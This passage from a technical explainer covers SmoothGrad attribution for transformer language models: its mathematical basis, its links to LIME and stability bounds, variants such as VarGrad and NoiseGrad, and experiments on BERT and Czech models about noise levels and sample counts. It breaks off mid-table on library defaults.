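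The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random pictures and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, which is evidence of plausibility. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a plain saliency map might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove correct information.

### The gradient of a blurred model

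As the sample count grows, the average settles on a limit that has a simple description. Differentiation and averaging can swap places, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big]=\nabla f_\sigma(\mathbf{x})\qquad\text{where}\qquad f_\sigma(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big]$$

The function $f_\sigma$ maps each point to the model's average output over noisy copies of that point. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of this smoothed version of the model.

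The rippled line $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ shows what blurring achieves. Its derivative is $1+5\cos(50x)$. Averaging a cosine over normal noise multiplies it by a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(50(x+\epsilon))\big]=e^{-50^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(50x)$$

With $\sigma=0.05$, the constant is $e^{-3.125}\approx0.044$. At $x=1$, where $\cos(50)\approx0.965$, the smoothed derivative is therefore $1+5\times0.044\times0.965\approx1.21$, compared with 5.82 without smoothing. It also changes much less when the input moves slightly:

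| $x$ | Plain derivative | Smoothed derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.82 | 1.21 |
| 1.03 | 2.65 | 1.07 |
| 1.06 | −3.59 | 0.80 |

The noise must be wide enough relative to the ripple's wavelength to smooth it out. With $\sigma=0.01$, the smoothed derivative at $x=1$ is still 5.26. Higher-frequency ripples are smoothed out at a smaller $\sigma$, because their frequency replaces 50 in the exponent.

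SmoothGrad can correct for saturation only when the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region of the function. For $\tanh(x)$ at $x=5$, noise with $\sigma=1$ raises the average derivative only from 0.00018 to 0.0013. Multiplying by the input gives 0.0065, although zeroing the input would lower the output by 0.9999. For $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, each smoothed derivative equals the probability that noise pushes the sum below 1. This is 0.08 for $\sigma=0.5$, whereas integrated gradients gives each input 0.5.

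With noise that large, the blurred model may also no longer behave like the original. A user can check this with almost no extra computation, since the forward passes already give the target's value on every noisy copy. If "negative" has a logit of 4 on the original prompt but averages 0.5 over the noisy copies, the scores describe a model that has largely lost the prediction.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient at all. They expanded the average as a series around the input and found the plain gradient plus terms containing higher derivatives, with no term that they could identify as smoothing. But those higher terms are the smoothing, written out at a single point. For the ripple, the series for the constant is

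$$1-3.125+4.883-5.086+3.974-\cdots=e^{-3.125}\approx0.044$$

The first few terms look nothing like a small number, yet together they cancel about 96% of the ripple.

### A straight line fitted to noisy copies

SmoothGrad is also closely related to LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved the connection with Stein's lemma, a result about the normal distribution. In one dimension, the lemma follows from integration by parts. If $p$ is the density of the noise, then $p'(\epsilon)=-\epsilon\,p(\epsilon)/\sigma^2$, and

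$$\int f'(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=-\int f(x+\epsilon)\,p'(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \epsilon\,f(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

The last integral is the covariance between the noisy input $a=x+\epsilon$ and the output. The same holds for every entry of every embedding, so in the limit SmoothGrad returns

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbf{a},f(\mathbf{a})\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

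An entry gets a large positive value if the target tends to be high on the copies where noise happened to raise that entry.

Agarwal and colleagues define C-LIME, a continuous form of LIME that adds normal noise to the input and fits a linear function to the outputs, weighting every copy equally. Its coefficients converge to the same limit as SmoothGrad because the slope of a least-squares line is also a covariance divided by a variance. The averaged gradient is thus the slope of the best straight-line approximation to the model over a neighbourhood, whereas the plain gradient is the slope at its centre.

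They tested this on small two-layer networks trained on tabular data with 2 to 15 features, such as company accounts used to predict bankruptcy. The two methods' explanations grew closer as the number of noisy copies rose, and SmoothGrad converged faster. For language models, SmoothGrad would need far less computation. An ordinary least-squares fit needs more forward passes than there are numbers in all the input embeddings, while each SmoothGrad backward pass gives a value for every slope.

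Despite the equivalence, SmoothGrad may still disagree with the LIME scores that standard software produces. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) places both methods in one framework, in which they differ mainly in how they choose samples. Ordinary LIME keeps or replaces whole features, so it never samples small changes to any of them. On a standard set of photographs, the distance between its samples and the original image was about 70% of the original's norm. For text, ordinary LIME measures something closer to the effect of removing words in combination, while SmoothGrad measures the effect of slightly perturbing all their embeddings.

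The proof also requires the function to have no jumps. If a function steps from 0 to 1, its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns zero, but a line fitted to noisy copies on both sides of the step slopes upwards. If a language model sends each token through a selection of subnetworks, its output can jump when noise changes the selection. SmoothGrad would miss the effect of those jumps, so the two methods could disagree no matter how many copies they used.

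### How stable the scores are

A method that gives unrelated scores for two nearly identical inputs is hard to trust. Agarwal and colleagues used the blurring to limit how quickly SmoothGrad's output can change. If the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, their theorem states that

$$\big\lVert \nabla f_\sigma(\mathbf{x})-\nabla f_\sigma(\mathbf{x}')\big\rVert_2\le\frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\rVert_2$$

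for any two inputs, whatever the number of dimensions. More noise gives a stronger guarantee.

This bound has the right form, but its constant is too small. Take $f(x)=|x|$, whose derivative is never larger than 1 in size. The smoothed derivative rises from −1 to 1, and its slope at zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma\approx0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. The proof wrongly equates the total variation distance between two distributions with an integral that is twice as large. Correcting this gives a valid bound of $G/\sigma$. Applying Stein's lemma to the gradient itself gives $0.80\,G/\sigma$, and the example shows that no smaller constant works for every function.

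In a transformer, $G$ may be so large that the bound is of little use. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient of layer normalization and finds it inversely proportional to the length of the input vector. The largest possible gradient therefore depends on the shortest vectors that could occur, including ones far from any real text. The bound also applies to the limit of infinitely many copies. With a finite number, two runs on the same prompt give different scores unless they use the same random numbers.

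Even a strong stability guarantee does not show that a method is faithful. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would be perfectly stable but useless. Raising $\sigma$ moves SmoothGrad in that direction, because the bound approaches zero as the averaged gradient becomes the same for every input.

In an experiment on images, SmoothGrad improved stability far more than faithfulness. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2022) computed attribution scores for 256 pictures of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. Its measure of instability fell from 0.076 with the plain gradient to 0.059 with SmoothGrad. Its measure of faithfulness, a correlation between scores and the effects of changing the corresponding pixels, rose only from 0.341 to 0.347, a tiny gain next to a spread of about 0.15. SmoothGrad's scores did fall more often on the digit, which by design contained the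 relevant evidence.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

"SmoothGrad times input" can refer to two different calculations. One averages the gradients and then multiplies by the clean embedding. The other multiplies each gradient by its own noisy embedding and averages the products:

$$A_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big]\cdot\mathbf{x}_i\qquad\qquad B_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i)\big]$$

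*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad as the average of any explanation method's output over noisy inputs, which leads to $B_i$. Captum's tool for noise averaging, NoiseTunnel, also leads to $B_i$. It creates the noisy copies, passes them to the user's chosen attribution method, and averages the results. Captum's gradient times input method multiplies the gradient by the input it receives, which inside NoiseTunnel is the noisy one. A user who wants $A_i$ has to run NoiseTunnel with a method that returns the signed gradient and then multiply the average by the clean embedding.

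Subtracting the two scores leaves $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i]$. Stein's lemma turns the average of noise times a function into $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative of that function. Here the functions are first derivatives of $f$, so

$$B_i-A_i=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_{ik}^2}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\Big]$$

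where $x_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of token $i$'s embedding. The extra term measures how the model curves near the input, and it doesn't depend on the token's embedding being a factor in the product. It can be large because it adds up over thousands of entries.

It can also change a score's sign. Let $f(x)=x-x^2$ with $x=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.3$. The averaged derivative is 0.2, so $A=0.2\times0.4=0.08$. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so $B=0.08-0.09\times2=-0.10$. Setting the input to zero would lower the function by 0.24, so the score should be positive, and only $A$ is.

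If the model is linear, the curvature is zero, so the two versions have the same limit, but $B_i$ still converges more slowly. Every copy has the same gradient $\mathbf{w}_i$, so a single copy gives $A_i$ exactly. The estimate of $B_i$ includes the product of $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the average noise, a random error that shrinks only as the number of samples grows. $A_i$ is the better choice unless someone wants the average score over noisy inputs.

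To get the benefit of smoothing, the norm also has to be taken after averaging. Averaging signed derivatives lets a ripple's positive and negative contributions cancel, but taking absolute values first prevents this. For the rippled line at $x=1$ with $\sigma=0.05$, the average absolute derivative is about 3.3, while the absolute value of the average derivative is 1.21. Averaging over more copies can't close this gap.

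Studies of language models also use the name SmoothGrad for other methods. *GrAInS* averages plain gradients of the target with respect to token embeddings. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) instead uses Captum to average integrated gradients over noisy inputs. With 50 steps and 20 noisy copies, that version takes 1,000 forward and backward passes. If the baseline stays fixed, its exact scores add up to the average output on the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline. This total generally differs from the output on the actual text minus the output at the baseline. A poor result for one of these methods is weak evidence about the other.

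### Noise and layer normalization

The choice between $A_i$ and $B_i$ matters most where layer normalization makes gradient times input nearly zero. In BERT, this happens at a token's summed embedding $\mathbf{z}$, because the gradient there is always almost exactly perpendicular to $\mathbf{z}$.

The same is true at every noisy copy, so

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\cdot(\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})=0$$

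and averaging these products gives zero for every token at any noise level. NoiseTunnel around gradient times input would therefore return only the tiny remainder and sampling can't improve it.

Multiplying by the clean vector is different. Each gradient is perpendicular to its own noisy vector, but those vectors point in slightly different directions, so their average gradient need not be perpendicular to $\mathbf{z}$. Rearranging the identity above and applying Stein's lemma gives

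$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big]\cdot\mathbf{z}=-\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_k^2}(\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\Big]$$

Consider again the simplified normalization that divides a vector by its length, with $\mathbf{z}=(3,4)$ and the first entry of the result, 0.6, as the target. These are the scores in the limit of many copies:

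| Noise level | Average of products with noisy vectors | Averaged gradient times clean vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.26 |

The nonzero scores can reasonably be interpreted as estimates of how the blurred model's target would change if a token's vector became slightly longer relative to the noise. A positive score means that the target would rise. Normalization removes the effect of a vector's length on its own, but a longer vector stands out more clearly from noise of a fixed size.

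This algebra suggests that noise can make multiplication by the input informative again in BERT, but experiments would have to establish whether the resulting scores are accurate. The example gives some reason for caution, since the score at moderate noise is a small fraction of the target and depends heavily on $\sigma$. Holding the normalization scale constant, as Ali and colleagues do, recovers the full 0.6 with a single backward pass.

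Adding noise only to the word embedding doesn't fix the averaged products either. The sum of the noisy word embedding and the position and segment embeddings is still perpendicular to the gradient, so the word's average product is exactly the negative of the averaged gradient's product with the position and segment embeddings. Unsmoothed gradient times input has the same defect.

### Squares, variances and other kinds of noise

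Besides the mean of the attributions across the noisy copies, Captum can compute the mean of their squares or their variance, which is called VarGrad. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For the rippled line at $x=1$ with $\sigma=0.05$, the mean derivative is 1.21, the variance is about 12.5 and the mean square is about 13.9. Nearly all of the mean square therefore comes from the ripple that SmoothGrad is meant to remove.

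Neither alternative keeps the sign. Seo and colleagues also found that VarGrad depends only on second and higher derivatives. Adding a linear function to the model changes the gradient by the same amount on every copy, so the variance stays the same. If a classifier added up a fixed weight for each word, VarGrad would give every word a score of zero, including the one that decided the classification. VarGrad can usefully show where the gradient is unstable, but it shouldn't serve as a measure of how much each token mattered.

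NoiseGrad adds noise to the model instead of the input. It multiplies every weight by a random number with a mean of 1, computes an explanation with the altered model, and averages the explanations over many such models. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input. Bykov and colleagues developed these methods from an alternative account of why SmoothGrad works. They observed that SmoothGrad's usual noise levels push many inputs across the boundary between two classes, which significantly lowers the network's accuracy. They suggest that averaging helps both by cancelling fluctuations and by including gradients from the steep region near the boundary. For example, where the function $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ is flat, its smoothed derivatives come entirely from noisy copies with $x_1+x_2<1$.

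On the digit pictures, NoiseGrad reduced instability to 0.022 and FusionGrad to 0.015, and their faithfulness scores were 0.364 and 0.370. These gains are larger than SmoothGrad's, though the improvement in faithfulness is still modest. Adding noise to the weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters would require generating 8 billion random numbers for each noisy copy of the model. The copies would also have different weights, which would make them much harder to batch.

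AdaptGrad adjusts the size of the input noise for each entry. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, point out that ordinary SmoothGrad often produces pixel values outside the range of the training data. In their sample of 1,000 photographs, noise at 20% of the range put 12.6% of the pixel values outside it. AdaptGrad sets the standard deviation of the noise for each value to the distance from that value to the nearer limit, divided by a constant (about 2.24 at their recommended setting). If pixels run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.22, a value of 0.9 gets 0.045, and a value of exactly 0 or 1 gets none.

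The original experiments used only images, and the reasoning applies poorly to text. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a noisy value within it is still a possible pixel. A noisy embedding will generally not match any token's embedding, even if each entry is kept within the range it takes across the vocabulary.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), a recent method for language models, also adds bounded noise to the input embeddings but doesn't use gradients. It scores tokens by how robust the model's prediction is to this noise. In the paper's tests on six large language models and three tasks, it outperformed gradient-based, attention-based and other perturbation-based methods. Noise can therefore be useful for attribution without averaging gradients, and a good result for Noiser isn't evidence for SmoothGrad.

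## How many noisy samples to draw and how much noise to add

SmoothGrad's noise level $\sigma$ determines which blurred version of the model the scores describe, and its sample count $n$ determines how closely the computed average approaches that version's exact gradient. Drawing more samples therefore can't make up for a badly chosen noise level. Much of the usual advice is based on pictures that researchers judged by eye. In the most detailed experiments on text, done at the University of West Bohemia with models that are small by current standards, the noise level mattered far more than the number of samples.

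### How quickly the random error shrinks

If a token's score varies across noisy copies with a standard deviation of $s$, its average over $n$ independent copies has a standard error, or typical random error, of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many copies.

The rippled line $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ gives concrete figures. These are the standard errors of its averaged derivative at $x=1$:

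| Noise level | Exact smoothed derivative | $n=5$ | $n=20$ | $n=50$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.26 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1.21 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With $\sigma=0.05$ and 20 copies, a result of 0.4 or 2.0 would not be unusual, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,250 copies. The average converges much faster with $\sigma=0.01$, but to 5.26, which still contains most of the ripple. With no noise, a single copy gives the exact average, which is the plain gradient, so fast convergence is not a reason to prefer a noise level.

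Agarwal and colleagues give a guarantee for the whole gradient vector. If the gradient is never longer than $G$, they state that

$$n\ge C\left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

copies keep the average within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the number of entries in the gradient and $C$ is a constant that they leave unspecified. Their proof allows each entry an error of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$, which would take about $d$ times as many copies if a single entry could be as large as $G$. The result survives by another route. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent draws can stray from its mean, gives

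$$n\ge\left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^2$$

with no dependence on $d$. For 95% confidence and an error of at most a tenth of $G$, this comes to about 1,190 copies, however long the text is.

Bounds like these are pessimistic because they allow for the worst function that fits the assumptions. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality for a single score. If the score always lies in a range of width $R$, then

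$$n=\frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

copies keep its error below $t$. The derivative of the rippled line ranges from −4 to 6, so an error below 0.5 with 95% confidence takes 738 copies by this formula. The derivative's actual spread at $\sigma=0.05$ implies that about 190 are enough.

Binder and colleagues show that the range for gradients can grow with the size of the weights in every layer. For a form of LRP that passes on only positive contributions, the scores lie between 0 and 1 whatever the weights, so the formula gives 184 noisy copies for an error below 0.1. The bound becomes useless for a version that also passes on negative contributions, where the range is 12.6 million with twelve layers and one common setting. Their analysis covers layers such as convolutions but not attention.

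Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer copies in practice than their theory predicts. SmoothGrad and their continuous form of LIME agreed closely with about 100 copies, and SmoothGrad's stability levelled off at about 200. Both methods needed fewer copies when there was less noise, and more when the network was poorly trained. These networks had only ten units per hidden layer. According to the formula, more dimensions don't necessarily require more copies, but a language model's gradients may vary much more relative to their average, so we can't assume that 100 copies would be enough.

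### Where the figure of 50 comes from

Smilkov and colleagues averaged a photograph classifier's gradients over different numbers of noisy copies, with noise set at 10%. They saw "little apparent change" in the heat maps beyond 50 copies. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) also recommends about 50, based on the values in earlier papers and the look of its own heat maps.

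*SAM* (2020) measured how similar heat maps made with 50 noisy copies of a picture were to maps made with 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps were almost identical for "robust" classifiers, which are trained to resist small changes to their inputs. But the similarity depended on the classifier, so a number of copies that suits one may not suit another. The maps were also highly sensitive to the noise level.

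A viewer of an image heatmap blends neighbouring pixels, which hides some of the random error in each, but a reader of token scores often wants to know which single word ranked highest. Two words with similar scores can still swap ranks as more samples are added, long after the overall pattern has settled.

### The Pilsen experiments

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods for Explainable NLP with Transformers* (2022), Bartička, Pražák and colleagues built one English and one Czech test set for attribution methods. They concluded that slightly worse but much faster methods could replace some of the best ones. Bartička extended this work in his master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers* (2023), by training five copies of each of seven models and varying the number of samples, the noise level and the baselines.

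The English test uses sentences from film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of individual words. It measures how often a method's top-scoring word ranks first in those ratings, and how much the top three and top five words overlap. The four models are versions of BERT with 11 to 110 million parameters.

The Czech test uses news articles averaging 292 tokens, divided into 37 categories. The news agency had attached keywords to each article, and Bartička kept those strongly associated with a category. A method's score is the share of these keywords in the article that appear among the method's top 5, 10 or 15 tokens. The models are Czert (a Czech BERT with 110 million parameters), the multilingual MiniLMv2 (107 million) and small-e-czech (14 million).

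Both tests include only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.6. Attributions score higher when they agree with human judgement, so the tests measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

These are the results for the top word in English, averaged over the five trained copies:

| Method | Samples or steps | BERT-base | BERT-medium | BERT-small | BERT-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
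| Random scores | | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| Plain gradient | | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.164 |
| Gradient times input | | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.196 |
| SmoothGrad | 20 | 0.125 | 0.137 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| | 50 | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| | 100 | 0.127 | 0.143 | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 20 | 0.330 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| | 50 | 0.341 | 0.411 | 0.428 | 0.429 |
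| | 100 | 0.362 | 0.422 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 | 0.251 | 0.384 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| | 50 | 0.282 | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| | 100 | 0.290 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.365 |
| | 200 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.364 | 0.402 |
| | 500 | 0.403 | 0.407 | 0.394 | 0.423 |
| Chefer and colleagues | | 0.265 | 0.339 | 0.378 | 0.283 |

KernelSHAP replaces random sets of tokens and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The method by Chefer and colleagues combines relevance propagation with the gradients of the attention weights.

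The table below shows the share of keywords among the top five tokens for the Czech articles. Where a cell has three figures, they are for 20, 50 and 100 samples or steps, or for 100, 200 and 500 samples with KernelSHAP.

| Method | Czert | MiniLMv2 | small-e-czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| Plain gradient | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.164 |
| Gradient times input | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.150 |
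| SmoothGrad | 0.161 / 0.162 / 0.162 | 0.189 / 0.188 / 0.188 | 0.171 / 0.174 / 0.174 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.271 / 0.275 / 0.276 | 0.285 / 0.292 / 0.293 | 0.211 / 0.217 / 0.220 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 / 0.256 / 0.256 | 0.295 / 0.295 / 0.295 | 0.286 / 0.286 / 0.286 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.117 / 0.119 / 0.162 | 0.153 / 0.152 / 0.190 | 0.105 / 0.110 / 0.155 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.217 | not tested | not tested |

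Bartička calls SmoothGrad times input the best method overall. By these measures, it ranked first on four of the seven models. KernelSHAP ranked first on BERT-base, integrated gradients was clearly best on small-e-czech, and the two gradient methods practically tied on MiniLMv2.

### What the extra copies bought

According to Bartička, increasing the number of noisy copies from 20 to 50 helped considerably on the English test, and going from 50 to 100 helped less. This is true of the three smaller models, but BERT-base gained 0.011 from the first increase and 0.021 from the second. For its top three and top five words, the two gains were about equal.

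If the overlap lost to random error were proportional to the standard error, the first increase would raise the overlap roughly twice as much as the second. For BERT-base, the second increase brought the larger gain. This may be chance, or 100 copies may still have been too few for this model. Bartička tried no larger number.

The reported standard deviation of about 0.01 is between the five trained copies of BERT-base, so it mainly reflects how much the models differ and can't show how much the noise draws matter. Measuring that would require scoring the same sentences several times with the same trained copy, drawing new noise each time. The average score could also stay stable while the explanations of individual sentences change. For example, a method might find the right word in 36% of sentences on every run, but in different sentences each time.

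The choice of target may have wasted some of the noisy copies. Bartička used probabilities as the target, so copies on which the model is undecided have larger gradients and dominate the average. Averaging copies with unequal weights $w_k$ is about as precise as averaging $(\sum w_k)^2/\sum w_k^2$ equally weighted copies. For two copies with probabilities $p$ of 0.50 and 0.99, weighted by $p(1-p)$, this comes to 1.08 copies. Using a logit difference as the target would avoid the problem.

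On the Czech articles, the gains almost stopped at 20 copies. Going from 20 to 100 added 0.005 to 0.009. The scores of individual tokens needn't be more precise there, because the Czech test doesn't depend on the order of the top five tokens, and any of several keywords can count.

### Why SmoothGrad alone did so badly

Without multiplication by the input, SmoothGrad found the top word in BERT-base about 12% of the time, slightly less often than the plain gradient. Bartička suggests this is because smoothing evens out the scores while his measures favor sharp ones. But the measures use only the order of the scores, so moving every score halfway toward the average would not change the results.

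A more likely cause is that he reduced each gradient to a number by taking the signed mean of its entries. That mean is hard to interpret, and averaging over noisy copies doesn't change that. The low figures for the plain gradient and for SmoothGrad alone are therefore weak evidence about versions that take a norm. Multiplying by the input first avoids the problem, since the mean of the products ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does.

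Bartička also suggests that multiplication helps because important words have longer embeddings. This is probably not the main reason, because multiplication improved the score only when combined with smoothing. Without smoothing, gradient times input scored 0.118 on BERT-base, against 0.145 for the plain gradient. Averaging the gradients before multiplying by the clean embedding, as Bartička did, may have helped by avoiding the cancellation that layer normalization causes in BERT. The rise from 0.118 to 0.362 with smoothing fits this explanation, although removing ripples could also have contributed.

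### Steps, baselines and KernelSHAP

Extra steps helped integrated gradients only on BERT-base. For the other six models, 20 steps did as well as 100.

The choice of baseline mattered more. Bartička compared four baselines. For the top word in BERT-base, zero vectors scored 0.293, padding tokens 0.255, the average embedding 0.186, and a custom input, constructed to leave the English models undecided, 0.104. Zero vectors were the best choice or close to it on all the English models, while padding did slightly better on MiniLMv2 and small-e-czech. He didn't try the mask token, which did much better than padding in Enguehard's tests.

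For KernelSHAP, he did try the mask token, the padding token and the unknown-word token, and none was consistently best. With 200 samples on BERT-base, the padding token was best for the top word (0.373) but worst for the top three (0.386, against 0.413 for the unknown-word token).

A KernelSHAP sample takes one forward pass, while a SmoothGrad copy also takes a backward pass, which needs roughly as much computation. On BERT-base, KernelSHAP scored 0.367 with 200 samples and SmoothGrad scored 0.362 with 100 copies, so the two were about equal for the same computation. On the three smaller English models, SmoothGrad times input gave clearly better scores for the computation it used.

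KernelSHAP has a more basic problem on long texts because it must estimate one coefficient per token, and 100 or 200 samples are too few to determine 292 coefficients for a 292-token article. In an extra test by Bartička on one copy of small-e-czech, the share of keywords KernelSHAP found rose from 0.155 with 500 samples to 0.189 with 1,000 and 0.217 with 2,000. SmoothGrad times input reached the same level with 50 noisy copies of the input.

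### The effect of overfitting

The English models showed signs of overfitting, meaning that they had begun to fit their training examples at the expense of new ones. Bartička therefore trained BERT-base for one to five passes over the data, called epochs, and repeated the top-word test:

| Method | Samples or steps | 1 epoch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.145 |
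| Gradient times input | | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 20 | 0.367 | 0.331 | 0.313 | 0.315 | 0.301 |
| | 50 | 0.384 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| | 100 | 0.409 | 0.360 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.205 |
| | 50 | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.243 | 0.216 |
| | 100 | 0.340 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.258 | 0.242 |
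| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| Chefer and colleagues | | 0.339 | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.218 | 0.258 |

KernelSHAP's score hardly changed, so the model probably still used the words people consider important, but the gradients had become worse at identifying them. With 100 samples or steps, SmoothGrad times input lost about a fifth of its score and integrated gradients lost nearly 30%. Going from 50 to 100 steps raised the integrated gradients score by 0.026 after five epochs, compared with only 0.002 after one.

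Bartička attributes the decline to erratic gradients at unrealistic inputs, which are more common on a path from zero than among noisy samples close to the text. Growing confidence could produce a similar pattern, because as a model becomes more certain, its probability changes over a shorter part of the path and evenly spaced steps catch less of the change. Repeating the test with logits would help separate these explanations. The table gives no spread between trained copies, so small differences mean little.

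### How much noise is too much

Bartička set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the difference between the largest and smallest input values, as Smilkov and colleagues had done for pictures. He tried fractions of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 with 50 copies, using three trained copies of each model. These are the results for SmoothGrad times input, for the top word in English and the top five tokens in Czech:

| Model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Random scores |
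|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.343 | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.056 |
| BERT-medium | 0.410 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.064 |
| BERT-small | 0.424 | 0.354 | 0.299 | 0.059 |
| BERT-mini | 0.406 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.065 |
| Czert | 0.264 | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.058 |
| MiniLMv2 | 0.295 | 0.301 | 0.263 | 0.102 |
| small-e-czech | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.178 | 0.054 |

On BERT-base, raising the noise fraction from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the method's performance by 0.227, about seven times the gain from increasing the number of copies from 20 to 100. SmoothGrad without multiplication fell to the level of random scores. On images, however, Bykov and colleagues got their best SmoothGrad explanations in most cases with a fraction of 0.2.

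For four of the seven models, the best fraction was the smallest one tried, so the true optimum may be lower. Bartička also chose the noise levels and the baselines on the same texts he used for the main results, which makes both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients look slightly better than they are.

A fraction of 0.15 sounds modest, but noise in an embedding adds up over hundreds or thousands of entries. Each entry of the noise has an average square of $\sigma^2$, so the squared length of the whole noise vector is about $\sigma^2d$, where $d$ is now the number of entries in one embedding. The length is therefore

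$$\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\rVert\approx\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

and the useful comparison is with the length of the embedding itself. Suppose that the entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, which makes the embedding about $s\sqrt{d}$ long. A sentence of 24 tokens with 768 entries each has 18,432 values, and the gap between the largest and smallest of that many values is typically about $8s$. A fraction of 0.05 then gives $\sigma=0.4s$, so the noise is 0.4 times as long as the embedding. In high dimensions, random noise is also nearly perpendicular to the embedding, which determines how far it turns the vector:

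| Fraction of range | Noise length ÷ embedding length | Angle between clean and noisy embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 22° |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 50° |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 63° |

Layer normalization preserves little except direction, so a 50° turn drastically changes the input. Real embeddings may contain a few unusually large entries, which widen the range, so the same fraction of it adds even more noise. Longer texts also widen the range, because a larger set of values tends to include more extreme ones. For 292 tokens, the range grows to about $9s$.

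The ratio is only a guide, because noise spreads over every direction, and a model that relies on only a few of them may be less affected than the angle suggests. The best noise level also differs between models, and for BERT-mini it was 0.15. Bartička doesn't report embedding lengths, so his results can't show whether the smaller models received less noise relative to their embeddings or were less affected by it.

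### Library defaults

Software libraries disagree about both settings. Interpreto is a library for text models, while InterpretDL has separate SmoothGrad tools for pictures and text. Xplique and PnPXAI are more general explanation libraries. Their defaults, with those of Captum, are:

| Library | Copies | Noise setting |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | 5 | $\sigma=1.0$ |
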